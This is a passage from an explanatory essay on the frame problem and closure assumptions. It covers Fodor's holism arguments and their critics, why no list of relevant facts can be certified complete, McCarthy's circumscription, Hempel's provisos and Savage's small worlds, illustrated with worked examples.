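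Goodman argued that whether a word like "green" or "grue" needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with. He was replying to the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition contains a date. "Bleen" is defined like "grue", but with blue and green exchanged. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then".

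Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have used in successful predictions. Fodor cited this as an example of holism, because it makes the support for a claim about emeralds depend partly on the whole history of earlier predictions.

In 1987 Fodor invented a property to raise a difficulty for the technical frame problem. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so when he switches the fridge off, he changes a property of every particle in the universe. This conflicts with the observation that most actions leave most things unchanged, which is what makes the default rule that replaced the frame axioms appealing.

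"Most things" has no definite meaning until somebody decides which things to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions setting off a bomb, which affects most properties of most objects in a room, but few actions change so much if only ordinary properties count. If properties like being a fridgeon also count, one can invent a similar property for any action, and then even scratching your nose changes the whole universe.

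The change is easy to represent with a single rule that every particle is a fridgeon when the fridge is on and none is when it is off. A program then needs to store only the state of the fridge, and can work out whether a particle is a fridgeon only when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits this point to the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, concludes that the difficulty lies in the ontology, meaning the choice of objects and properties that a description recognises. The default rule is justified only if the ontology is suitable, and it is hard to name the principle that admits colours and excludes fridgeons.

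Fridgeons are also less dangerous than grue. People who expect emeralds to stay grue will be wrong about their colour, whereas people who keep track of fridgeons will waste their time but believe nothing false, as long as they remember the rule. An engineer can leave fridgeons out of a robot's vocabulary because being a fridgeon makes no difference to what a particle does.

That is a good reason, but it depends on knowledge of how particles behave. Before anyone knew about carbon-14, the fact that a tree ring grew during a solar storm would have seemed just as irrelevant.

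### The globality argument

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor used holism to attack a theory he had done much to establish. According to the computational theory of mind, thinking consists of operations on mental symbols, and these operations depend only on the symbols' syntax, which is roughly what kind of symbols they are and how they fit together. A symbol's syntax stays the same wherever the symbol occurs, as the spelling of a word does. But the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago and not a plan to drive there. Fodor concluded that a thought's syntax cannot determine how much the thought complicates a plan.

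Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, set the argument out in ten steps, which run as follows in slightly simplified wording ("theory" here covers plans too):

1. A belief can make a theory simpler or more complex.
2. The simplicity of a theory matters to thinking.
3. So what a belief contributes to the simplicity of a theory matters to thinking.
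4. By definition, the simplicity of a belief is whatever determines, for any theory one adds it to, how much it simplifies or complicates that theory.
5. So the simplicity of a belief matters to thinking.
6. If the computational theory is true, the simplicity of a belief must be the same in every context.
7. If it is the same in every context, the belief must add a constant amount to the complexity of any theory, or subtract a constant amount.
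8. If the amount is constant, the same belief cannot make a tiny difference to one theory and a large difference to another.
9. But the same belief can make a tiny difference to one theory and a large difference to another.
10. So the computational theory is false.

Ludwig and Schneider reject step 7 because it treats what a thing contributes as the same as the result of adding it. A gram of matter has the same mass wherever one puts it. Adding it to the Moon would make almost no difference to the Moon's size, but adding it to a star on the brink of collapse could make an enormous difference. Fodor had drawn the same distinction. Adding "John loves Mary" to a text always contributes three words, but whether the total is odd or even depends on the text. He denied that simplicity works like this, arguing that thoughts don't contribute the same degree of complexity to every theory.

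A little notation makes the mistake easier to see. Write C(T) for the complexity of a theory T, and T + B for the theory with belief B added. According to step 7, there must be a fixed number c(B) such that, for every theory,

C(T + B) = C(T) + c(B)

The computational theory requires much less, only that the syntax of B and the syntax of T together determine C(T + B). Suppose we measure a plan's complexity by its number of steps. The belief that there will be no wind might turn a three-step plan to sail into a five-step plan that includes finding an engine and buying fuel, but leave a two-step plan to drive unchanged. The belief has the same syntax in both cases, and a program that operates on the belief and the plan together can compute both results.

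Ludwig and Schneider call the argument self-defeating because Fodor's own premises refute step 7. In step 4, Fodor defines the simplicity of a belief as a single property that fixes the belief's effect on every theory, so it cannot vary from one theory to the next. In step 9, he claims that the effects do vary. A constant property can therefore have varying effects, contrary to step 7.

Fodor may have chosen a bad definition, so Ludwig and Schneider construct a second argument on his behalf. It assumes that beliefs are simple in the same sense as theories and that this kind of simplicity is additive. They doubt the first assumption, since a plan may be complex because it has many steps, and a belief has no steps. They refute the second with shapes, counting a shape as simpler if it has fewer sides. Three equal squares arranged in an L form a shape with six sides, and adding a fourth square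 to fill the gap reduces the number to four. Attaching the same square to the middle of a larger square's side raises the number from four to eight.

This leaves open whether the computational theory is true. Ludwig and Schneider concede that one can define a property that nothing has, so whether fixed properties of beliefs explain all their effects on theories is an empirical question. They think it likely that these properties do, because scientists have not so far found a basic law about a property that things have only in relation to other things. Kepler's laws are about planets, and being a planet is such a property, but physicists can explain those laws with more general ones that don't mention planets. That is reasonable evidence, though it comes mostly from sciences very unlike psychology.

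Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, raises a different doubt, about whether thinking is global at all. A rational person ought to prefer simple theories, but this doesn't show that anyone's mind works that way. Wilson argues that even if people do end up with fairly simple and stable beliefs, the processes that produce those beliefs need not share these features. Similarly, a flock of starlings has a shape, although each bird responds only to its neighbours. This argument weakens Fodor's case that a mind must measure its whole belief system. It is less help in judging whether a conclusion is well supported, because local processes that usually produce a coherent set of beliefs may fail to do so in a particular case.

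Fodor considered letting the computation range over the whole theory at once, but objected that a mind could not search everything it believes each time it had to decide something as trivial as whether to carry an umbrella. This objection is much weaker than the one in the ten steps, because it would imply only that the computation takes too long, not that it could not exist.

The relevance problem also returns here. Ludwig and Schneider treat it as separate from the globality argument and think it survives. Their example of an unexpected connection is a cold day that reminds someone of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, because it was cold when they first heard it. They regard how people find useful connections as an empirical puzzle. Past failures are some evidence that the puzzle is hard, but nobody has shown that it has no solution. Schneider's *Yes, it does* likewise dismisses the worry about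 global properties as a "non-problem" and calls relevance "a serious research issue".

Their reply to Fodor assumes that the relevant belief has already been found. Given the plan to sail to Chicago and the belief about the wind, a program can compute how the belief affects the plan. But the program still needs a way to retrieve that belief instead of one about Beethoven, and its designers need some reason to think that it has not missed another belief that would also upset the plan.

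## Why no fixed list of relevant facts can be certified

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor illustrated the designers' difficulty with a robot that has to telephone Mary. Once the robot has dialled, it should revise some of its beliefs and leave most alone. It should now believe that its line is engaged and nobody else can get through, but its beliefs about Mary's number and hair colour should stay the same. Fodor made three claims about which beliefs the robot ought to recheck, and regarded them all as self-evident.

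He claimed that no fixed set of beliefs is the right one to recheck after every action. Even a separate set for each kind of action would not be enough, because a phone call at noon disturbs nobody, but one at three in the morning may wake Mary's children.

He also claimed that new beliefs don't come labelled with the old beliefs they should affect. Suppose the robot hears that the clocks went back last night in the country where Mary lives. It should now reconsider whether she is awake, even though the news has nothing to do with telephones.

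Finally, he claimed that nobody can pick out the beliefs to recheck by how recently the robot acquired them, how general they are, or what they mean. The robot's belief that Mary works nights may be years old, it concerns one person, and its meaning has no obvious connection with dialling a number.

Fodor suggested that anyone who doubted this should imagine the robot as a scientist and its action as an experiment. Asking which beliefs to recheck is then the same as asking how to adjust one's beliefs to experience, and Fodor had already argued that the answer may depend on any of those beliefs.

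His three claims rule out simple filters, but not a clever combination of filters that usually works, and people evidently have something like that. A filter that never discards anything important is much harder to build. Lormand, in a chapter reprinted in Fetzer's *Epistemology and Cognition* (1991), points out that even the facts that distracted Dennett's robots could matter. If squeaking wheels set off the bomb, the robot needs to know how many times the wheels will turn. If someone has painted the walls to camouflage the door, it needs to know what colour the walls are.

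### When to stop thinking

In 1987 Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Stephens (2008) recounts in *How to Stop Thinking* that it arises for anyone who wants to consider a non-arbitrary sample of the relevant evidence before forming a belief, because they have to decide when they have looked at enough. Unlike the blink reflex, a person's thinking can draw on everything they know, so it has no natural stopping point.

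Stephens's example is choosing which shoes to wear. You consider the weather, where you are going and whether the shoes are comfortable. You don't ask who stitched the soles, and normally you are right not to. But if the factory has just recalled every pair that one careless worker stitched, the answer matters, and you won't know that unless you have heard about the recall.

Hayes, who had introduced the frame problem with McCarthy, objected that Fodor had confused it with a problem about computing time. Hayes imagined a magic computer that could make any logical deduction instantly, and said that the frame problem would remain because somebody would still have to decide which axioms to put in. The magic computer would also solve only part of Hamlet's problem. A robot with such a computer could examine everything it believed, so it would never have to stop early. But it could not examine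 facts it had neither been told nor observed, so its list of considerations might still be incomplete.

Sperber and Wilson object that nobody considers all the relevant evidence. In their example, you are cooking for Granny and decide on osso bucco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You have forgotten that she once said you can't find good veal any more. They see no reason why a standard of rationality that required you to consider everything relevant in your memory wouldn't also cover everything relevant in libraries and other people's memories, which would make everyone irrational.

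They are right that you can reasonably stop thinking and start cooking dinner, because little harm is done if Granny dislikes the veal. It would be much less reasonable to certify that nothing else about Granny was relevant to the menu.

Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, argue that no physical system could meet Fodor's standard. On their reading, the standard forbids a reasoner from considering an arbitrary subset of the information that might be relevant. But people can rarely tell in advance what is relevant. Dietrich and Fields write that if people could, they would already know what mattered for curing AIDS or making warm superconductors. They conclude that every computer selects its information arbitrarily, and that every physical system does too, since a computer could simulate any physical system.

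This makes too much of the word "arbitrary". A doctor who orders a blood test because it has helped with similar patients isn't choosing at random, although the test may miss the cause of the illness. The examples support only the weaker conclusion that even a well-chosen sample of the evidence isn't guaranteed to include every relevant fact, but that is enough to argue against certifying a list.

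### Frames, scripts and a regress of contexts

In the 1970s, AI researchers proposed deciding what is relevant separately for each type of situation. Minsky suggested storing knowledge in "frames", descriptions of typical situations. A frame for a birthday party lists the facts that normally matter and includes defaults, such as that there will be a cake, which the program uses unless it is given other information. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed "scripts", which add the usual order of events. In their restaurant script, a customer enters, orders, eats and pays. If a program with this script reads that a man ordered a hamburger and left a large tip, it can infer that he ate the hamburger.

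Frames and scripts would greatly shorten the robot's search. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied that such proposals leave open how to draw the boundary. A frame contains what its programmer thought would matter, so it depends on an earlier judgement about relevance. If the programmer didn't think of nut allergies, the frame for birthday parties won't include them.

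Sperber and Wilson faced a related objection because they assume that human memory stores information in chunks of this kind. Dan Chiappe and André Kukla argued that a theorist who doesn't say what goes into a chunk can tailor the chunks to fit any result. Sperber and Wilson conceded that they had no theory of memory, but replied that psychologists can test experimentally which pieces of information people recall together. Such experiments could show which facts about birthday parties people recall together, but not whether those are all the facts that matter at the next party.

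Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought frames had a deeper flaw. A program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the right frame. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) argues that the program would need a second frame to recognise the situation, a third to recognise when to use the second, and so on without end, which Dreyfus called a regress of contexts.

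*Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of class notes on Dreyfus's work, gives the example of a jockey. The jockey's record is relevant to who will win a race. Wild flowers beside the track normally aren't, but they matter if the jockey is allergic to goldenrod and goldenrod is growing there. Someone could write a rule about allergies, but would then need rules about when to apply it. According to the notes, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat tried to write explicit rules of relevance and failed after more than a thousand. One failed project is weak evidence that the task is impossible, though it suggests that a complete set of rules, if one exists, would be large.

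The regress ends if a machine can recognise some situations without consulting a frame, as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without identifying the kind of room it is in. Dreyfus's argument therefore does not prove that machines cannot recognise contexts. But the machine has no further frame against which to check that initial recognition. If the robot mistakes a wake for a birthday party, it will retrieve facts relevant to a birthday party, even if its list for each occasion is correct.

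Programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided this problem by working with what they called micro-worlds, artificial situations in which they had fixed the few relevant features beforehand. A list of relevant facts can be complete in such a situation because someone has already decided what counts as relevant. Room temperature doesn't affect whether a chess move is legal, since the rules don't mention it, though it may affect whether the players finish the game.

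### The argument in five premises

Dietrich and Fields distinguish the robot's problem of keeping its beliefs up to date from the designer's problem of building a robot that can do so. The designer's problem is the one that matters for certification. Lormand adds a distinction between being smart, which depends on how a machine processes information, and being well informed, which depends on the information it has. He thinks AI researchers should concentrate on making machines smart and leave the facts to the sciences that study medicine, chess or train stations. That division of labour is sensible for AI research, but anyone who certifies that a list of facts is complete is vouching for the information, and so has to rely on those sciences.

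With that in mind, Fodor's claims about belief can be turned into an argument about lists:

1. What bears on what depends on how the world is connected.
2. We know the connections only in part, and we know them by nondemonstrative inference.
3. So every judgement that something is irrelevant is open to revision, and the reason for revising it may come from any quarter.
4. To certify a list as complete is to make such a judgement about everything off the list, including things that nobody has thought of.
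5. Someone who gives a certificate in advance promises that it will need no such revision.

Therefore nobody can certify a list as complete.

A fixed list of relevant facts may still turn out to be complete. A robot that consults the same fifty facts every day may never need another, but nobody could have guaranteed this at the start.

The claim that we know the connections only in part is the least controversial of the five. Chess and mathematics are exceptions, but a robot that moves a wagon or makes a telephone call is not working in either. The other four claims are open to objections.

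### How weakly the world is connected

Critics can accept that relevance depends on how the world is connected and still object that Fodor's picture of a single causal system leaves out how weak most of the connections are. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part.

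His example is a building divided into rooms, each divided into cubicles. The outside walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let in a little, and the partitions between cubicles let in a lot. At first the cubicles are all at different temperatures. After several hours, the temperature is nearly the same throughout each room, but the rooms still differ. After several days, it is nearly the same throughout the building.

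As an invented example, suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every half hour, and a difference between two rooms halves every two days. The table shows how much of an initial 10-degree difference remains in each case.

| Time | Between cubicles in one room | Between rooms |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 degrees | 10 degrees |
| After 3 hours | 0.16 degrees | 9.6 degrees |
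| After 2 weeks | practically nothing | 0.08 degrees |

Someone predicting the temperature of a cubicle this afternoon can therefore ignore the other rooms. A prediction for next week has to include them, but one thermometer in each room is enough. Ando and Simon (1961) proved a general version of this result in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They showed that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently in the short run, and that one variable for each part is enough to describe how the parts affect one another in the long run.

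Simon thought such systems are common in nature. The forces within a molecule are generally stronger than the forces between molecules, and people in the same department of a firm usually interact more with one another than with people in other departments. If most of the world is like this, short lists will often be good enough.

But Simon also observed that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small fraction of all conceivable systems, so we can't justifiably assume that a system is nearly decomposable without investigating it. He had to make an exception even for the economy, where household consumption has strong links with most industries. *Complex systems* (2011) gives further exceptions from politics. A business lobby may influence both a government's policies and a hospital company's strategy, so it doesn't belong inside either.

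The measurements that establish weak links may also cover only one kind of link. In Simon's building, the numbers describe how fast heat passes through the walls. If someone in another room telephones to ask you to open a window, your cubicle will get colder even though hardly any heat has passed through the wall between you. Simon also assumes that the outside walls are perfect insulators, which someone would have to check in a real building.

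### Laws and bounds that cover what nobody has listed

Physical laws seem to be a better defence against surprises, because they can exclude influences that nobody has thought of. A small torch battery stores about 10 kilojoules of energy, and heating a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules. Conservation of energy therefore prevents the battery from warming a litre of water by more than about 2.4 degrees, no matter who made the battery or what the wires are made of.

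This is a good objection to the claim that a reason to revise a judgement of irrelevance may come from anywhere, because nobody should expect a football result to overturn the conservation of energy. But the law limits only the heat that comes from the battery. If the water is also standing in the sun, it may warm by much more than 2.4 degrees.

Applying conservation of energy to a vessel's contents requires a list of the places where energy might be stored, and chemists' list was once incomplete. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde reported that radium gives off enough heat in an hour to melt more than its own weight of ice, without any chemical reaction. A chemist of 1890 would have been confident that no substance could give off heat at that rate for years. Energy is conserved in radium too, but some of its energy is stored in atomic nuclei, which nobody in 1890 knew about.

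So the premise should be worded more modestly. A judgement of irrelevance based on a physical law may be extremely reliable, but it still depends on the law being true and the situation being as described, and people have only nondemonstrative evidence for both.

The claim that certifying a list requires a judgement about everything off it is also too strong, if it means a separate judgement about each thing. Medical researchers can test a drug without a list of everything that affects recovery, or a separate judgement about each fact. They toss a coin for each patient to decide who gets the drug. Many unknown facts about the patients, such as undiscovered genes, may affect their recovery, but none can influence the coin. The two groups may still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

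Simon's analysis also covers many factors at once, since a single small number, which he calls epsilon (ε), is an upper limit on the strength of every link between rooms. A limit of this kind is less useful when nobody knows how many links there are. If each unlisted factor can change a temperature by at most ε, and there are n of them whose effects add up, then

total effect ≤ n × ε

If each factor can change the temperature by at most a hundredth of a degree, ten factors can change it by at most a tenth of a degree, but a thousand could change it by ten degrees. A limit on the total effect would be better. An engineer could estimate one by leaving the building empty for a month and recording how far its temperature drifts, which would include the effects of causes the engineer had never considered.

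Bounds like these refute the premise as it stands, because they let someone judge a whole class of omitted factors without knowing what is in it. But the engineer who relies on the measured drift assumes that next month will resemble this one, and the researchers who toss coins assume that patients elsewhere will respond like those in the trial. Each assumption is itself a judgement that certain differences don't matter. The premise should therefore be that anyone who certifies a list must either judge the omitted factors one by one or rely on a general claim that covers them, and that this claim also needs evidence.

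### What a certificate promises

Engineers who certify a bridge mean that the tests they have done and the margins they have allowed give them adequate grounds for confidence, not that nobody will ever find a reason to close it. In this sense of the word, a certificate is compatible with later revision, and the argument's last premise is false.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, illustrates the value and the limits of such certificates. The British authorities certified it as airworthy in 1952. Its makers had repeatedly pressurised a test section of the cabin to find out when the metal would crack from fatigue, and the section had lasted more than 15,000 simulated flights. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, one after 1,290 flights and the other after 900, and the authorities withdrew the certificate.

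Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue. Before testing the cabin section for fatigue, the makers had used it for a strength test at a much higher pressure. The strength test had stretched the metal at the points of greatest stress and made it more resistant to cracking, so the section lasted far longer than the cabins of the aircraft in service. The makers knew about the earlier test but did not realise it was relevant. A better index of their records would not have helped, because they lacked the background belief that connected the two tests.

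The certificate turned out to be mistaken, but it still had value. The tests behind it had ruled out many other faults, and the authorities were able to stop the flights by withdrawing it once they had evidence against it.

Engineers can sometimes quantify their confidence in a system's reliability, even when they have not listed every cause of failure. Suppose a robot completes 300 missions without a failure. If the missions were independent and each had at least a 1% chance of failure, the chance of such a run would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, whatever the causes. This reasoning works only if future missions are like the past ones in every way that matters. The Comets had made thousands of safe flights before 1954, but fatigue builds up with every flight, so the safety of a new aircraft was a poor guide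 to that of an older one.

One objection is that the argument would rule out all empirical knowledge, since nobody can guarantee that the sun will rise tomorrow or that the next emerald will be green. The philosopher James Fetzer regards the frame problem as an instance of the problem of induction, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls highly controversial. If he is right, the argument may seem to have no special bearing on lists.

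Most philosophers think that knowing something doesn't require a guarantee that you will never have reason to change your mind. If it did, the argument would abolish empirical knowledge. You can know that there is beer in the fridge because you put it there an hour ago, although someone might have drunk it since. In the same way, an engineer can know that a list is good enough for a particular job. The argument is only against promising in advance that no new information could show the list to be inadequate.

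That restriction applies to every empirical claim, but it causes more trouble for claims of completeness. You can check whether there is beer in the fridge by opening the door, but no single observation will confirm that a list omits nothing relevant, and nobody can inspect a sample of the factors that people have failed to think of. People can test the system as a whole, as in the 300 missions, or look at how often similar lists have turned out to omit something. This evidence may be good, but it is less direct than looking in the fridge.

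The strongest version of the argument, with its premises amended, is that nobody can guarantee in advance that a list of facts about the world will never need revising, unless the list defines the situation it is about, as the rules of chess do. Whether a list is complete for a given purpose depends on facts that people can learn only from evidence. That evidence never guarantees the conclusion, even when it consists of a well-tested law or a bound that covers every omitted factor at once. People can still have very good reason to rely on a list. How good that reason is depends on what they have tested and how closely the conditions of use resemble those of the tests. They also need to be able to change the list, or stop relying on it, when something they left out turns out to matter.

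## The assumption that nothing else matters

Anyone who draws a conclusion about the world from a limited model relies on a closure assumption, the assumption that nothing outside the model affects that conclusion. For example, if a train leaves at nine and takes two hours, we can correctly calculate that it will arrive at eleven, but a real train will do so only if no signal fails and nothing blocks the line.

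If nobody can guarantee that a list of relevant facts is complete, nobody can guarantee a closure assumption, the assumption that nothing outside the list matters. People still have to make this assumption every time they use such a list. Researchers in AI, the philosophy of science and decision theory each encountered it while working on other problems.

### The rowboat and the river

McCarthy called this the qualification problem. Suppose a programmer wants to write a rule for when someone can cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. The programmer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

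McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals* (1980) explores the difficulty with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. A convenient way to solve the puzzle is to describe each stage by three digits, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The journey begins at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution takes eleven crossings:

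331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000

McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge that the puzzle never mentions. If you rule out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. If you give up and explain the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. All this is compatible with the words of the puzzle. The three digits exclude it because they leave nowhere to record a bridge or a leak, but the step from the words to the digits isn't a deduction.

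McCarthy's way of making that step is called circumscription. It lets a program conjecture that the only things of a certain kind are those that must exist given the stated facts. In the puzzle it works like this:

1. The program believes that people can use a boat to cross a river unless something prevents it.
2. Nothing in the puzzle, or in the program's common-sense knowledge, implies that something prevents it.
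3. The program therefore conjectures that nothing does.

More exactly, the program considers every situation that fits the facts and discards any that would still fit them with some of its obstacles removed. The choice of what to minimise matters because a program that minimised objects of every kind might conclude that there are no oars, since nobody mentioned those either. McCarthy's program minimises obstacles, and a lack of oars is an obstacle. The drawback is that the program has to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing.

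Like Reiter's default rule, circumscription is non-monotonic. If someone adds that there is a bridge a mile upstream and that the boat leaks, the program's conjectures no longer follow, although neither fact contradicts anything in the puzzle.

Circumscription sometimes assumes too much. In an example from Reiter, a coin lands on a chessboard, so it touches a white square, a black square or both. Minimising what the coin touches rightly rules out the floor and the fridge, but it also rules out the coin lying across two squares. The scheme that allowed Fred to survive the shooting was also a form of circumscription. Logicians have since found versions that avoid these mistakes.

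Circumscription is a precise way to make a closure assumption, but no version of it can provide evidence that the assumption is true, a limitation McCarthy pointed out himself. Puzzle solvers can assume there is no bridge because, by convention, the setter has mentioned everything that matters. If six people on a real riverbank asked you for help, you would be wise to look for a bridge. Circumscription is a rule of inference in puzzles, McCarthy writes, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". In *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, another part of the same work, he describes its conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. A program might act on such a conjecture immediately or look for more facts first.

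McCarthy also considered saying simply that a bridge is improbable, but he doubted that anyone could assign probabilities to a situation this odd. He also thought that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges and sea monsters occur to them, so at that point they have nothing to assign a probability to.

### Provisos in physics

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that even a mature science with exact laws needs the same kind of assumption as a rule about rowboats. His first example in *Provisoes* (Hempel, 1988) is a metal bar to which iron filings cling. The bar is presumably a magnet, so if you break it in two, both halves should be magnets. If you then hang the halves close together on long threads, they should swing into a straight line. But a strong magnetic field in the room could turn them parallel to each other instead, and a draught would also spoil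 the result. If you broke the bar at a high temperature, the halves might no longer be magnets. The prediction therefore assumes, among other things, that there is no draught, which the theory of magnetism doesn't guarantee.

Hempel called the missing premise a proviso. It is the assumption that no factors are present, other than those already specified, that could affect the outcome. If T is the theory, S₁ the description of the starting conditions, S₂ the prediction and P the proviso, then

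P, S₁ and T together imply S₂

but S₁ and T usually don't imply it on their own.

This goes further than the Duhem-Quine thesis, which is about which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Someone who knew every law of magnetism still could not deduce how the two halves would hang, because the missing premise is about a particular room at a particular time. The proviso is true only if S₁ includes every factor that affects the outcome, even those nobody knows about, so using all the available information isn't enough.

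The proviso can be hard to put into words. Hempel thought that everyday words such as "bar" and "thread" are generally not enough, because one has to exclude things like magnetic fields. He wondered whether even the vocabulary of physics is enough. An astronomer who predicts the motion of a double star, two stars that orbit each other, has to exclude electric forces, friction, radiation pressure and "any telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". Newton's law of gravitation has no terms for these.

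Hempel then gave a solution for this case, which he owed to the philosopher Michael Friedman. In Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and "force" means the total force from every source. The astronomer can therefore write the proviso in one line:

total force on each star = gravitational pull of the other star

This excludes the angels without naming them, but the astronomer still needs some reason to believe that it is true of these two stars.

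Probabilities don't remove the need for provisos. A physicist might make the weaker claim that magnets hung in this way usually line up, but the theory of magnetism doesn't cover how often draughts occur. Someone could measure how often draughts disturb the magnets in a particular laboratory, but they would then have to assume that nothing about the laboratory will change.

Lange (1993) took Hempel's problem to be about the laws themselves. A heated metal bar is supposed to expand in proportion to the rise in temperature, but it may not if someone is hammering on its ends, so the law as stated is false. If we add "unless something interferes", we seem to be claiming only that the bar will expand in proportion unless it doesn't.

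Earman and Roberts (1999) argue in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* that this is a misreading. On their account, Hempel's provisos are conditions for applying a theory, and the fundamental laws need no such qualification. If Newton's second law is true, it holds whatever forces are acting. Earman and Roberts accept that generalizations in other sciences do need qualifying. Economists expect a product's price to rise when demand rises and supply stays the same, but a natural disaster, an outbreak of irrationality or sellers' ignorance of the demand could prevent this, and nobody can list every possible exception.

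Earman and Roberts are right about the laws, but this helps the astronomer only a little. If the law has no exceptions, all the uncertainty is about whether the astronomer has counted every force. They acknowledge that a theory may be false and may omit relevant factors.

Physicists can test their proviso because it is exact. They can multiply an object's mass by its observed acceleration and subtract the forces they have counted. Anything left over is due to a force they missed, a force they miscalculated or an error in the law. The Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, for example, were slowing down more than expected, by a little under a billionth of a metre per second every second. Some physicists suggested changing the law of gravity, but in 2012 a team led by Slava Turyshev attributed the effect to heat, which the spacecraft gave off more strongly in one direction than the other. Economists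 have no comparable calculation to show how much they have left out when they explain a price.

A proviso can also become an excuse, because a scientist who can always blame an unnamed disturbance never has to admit a mistake. Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on tiny drops of oil and reported that they were all whole multiples of a smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft found smaller charges in similar experiments. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that some of the oil had evaporated or that the batteries had run down. Ehrenhaft took great pains to exclude such disturbances and still found smaller charges, and nobody ever fully explained why. But other people could not generally reproduce his results, while Millikan's ideas succeeded in different applications. Millikan was right about the smallest charge, but his diaries contain deviant measurements that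 he never published, sometimes without even a guess at what had gone wrong.

Hempel thought that scientists normally look only for disturbances of kinds that accepted theories recognise. This is sensible, because nobody knows how to shield an experiment from telekinesis, but their checks will miss any kind of influence they have no theory for. Hempel mentions a photographic plate that went dark in a closed desk drawer, where a physicist checking for every known source of light would have found none. He credits the discovery to Wilhelm Röntgen, but it sounds more like Henri Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity in 1896.

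The problem may also lie in the theory's terms. In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. A careful scientist might have assumed that nothing else was affecting the flow of caloric between two bodies. But caloric does not exist, so listing more influences on its flow would not have corrected the mistake.

### Jones's car

The American statistician Leonard Savage faced the same difficulty in the theory of rational choice. In his theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it. The best act is the one with the highest expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

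Savage (1972) writes in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, that ideally a person would make only one decision, how to live. They would consider every way the world might be, a complete picture that Savage calls the grand world. Nobody can consider all of this, so people work with small worlds, which group many detailed possibilities into a few states and outcomes.

Savage's example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The pleasure he gets from each option is a definite outcome in the small world, but it is really another gamble. How much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money.

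Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones has a 0.5 chance of getting the holiday. The convertible is worth 10 to him if he does and 0 if he doesn't, and the sedan is worth 4 either way. The convertible's expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is higher than the sedan's 4.

However, convertibles are relatively fragile, so Jones now divides the holiday into two cases. There is a 0.3 chance that he goes and the car survives, which is worth 10, and a 0.2 chance that he goes and it breaks down in a remote place, which is worth −10.

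| What happens | Probability | Convertible | Sedan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No holiday | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Holiday, convertible would survive | 0.3 | 10 | 4 |
| Holiday, convertible would break down | 0.2 | −10 | 4 |
| Expected value | | 1 | 4 |

The sedan is now clearly the better choice. Jones's tastes and the chance of a holiday haven't changed, and his original arithmetic was correct.

He didn't go wrong by using only two states, either. He could have kept them and still got the right answer if he had given the convertible the correct value on holiday, which is its average over the two cases:

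(0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10)) ÷ 0.5 = 2

With a value of 2 instead of 10, the simple calculation gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as the detailed one. In general, a coarse model ranks acts correctly if it values each outcome at the average that a finer model would give it. But Jones could discover that the average was 2 only by considering breakdowns, and the finer model may itself leave out further cases, such as a breakdown in a village with a good garage, which would perhaps be pleasant.

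Jones doesn't need the exact average to make the right choice. The convertible beats the sedan as long as its value on holiday is above 8, because half of 8 is 4. If it breaks down on a fraction q of such holidays, its value on holiday is 10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 10 − 20q, which is above 8 only if q is below 10%. In the table q is 40%. If a mechanic had assured Jones that the risk was under 5%, he would have had enough reason to ignore it. Jones therefore needs only a fairly weak closure assumption, that whatever he has left out doesn't change which car is better. But he can calculate how much risk he can ignore only for a risk he has thought of.

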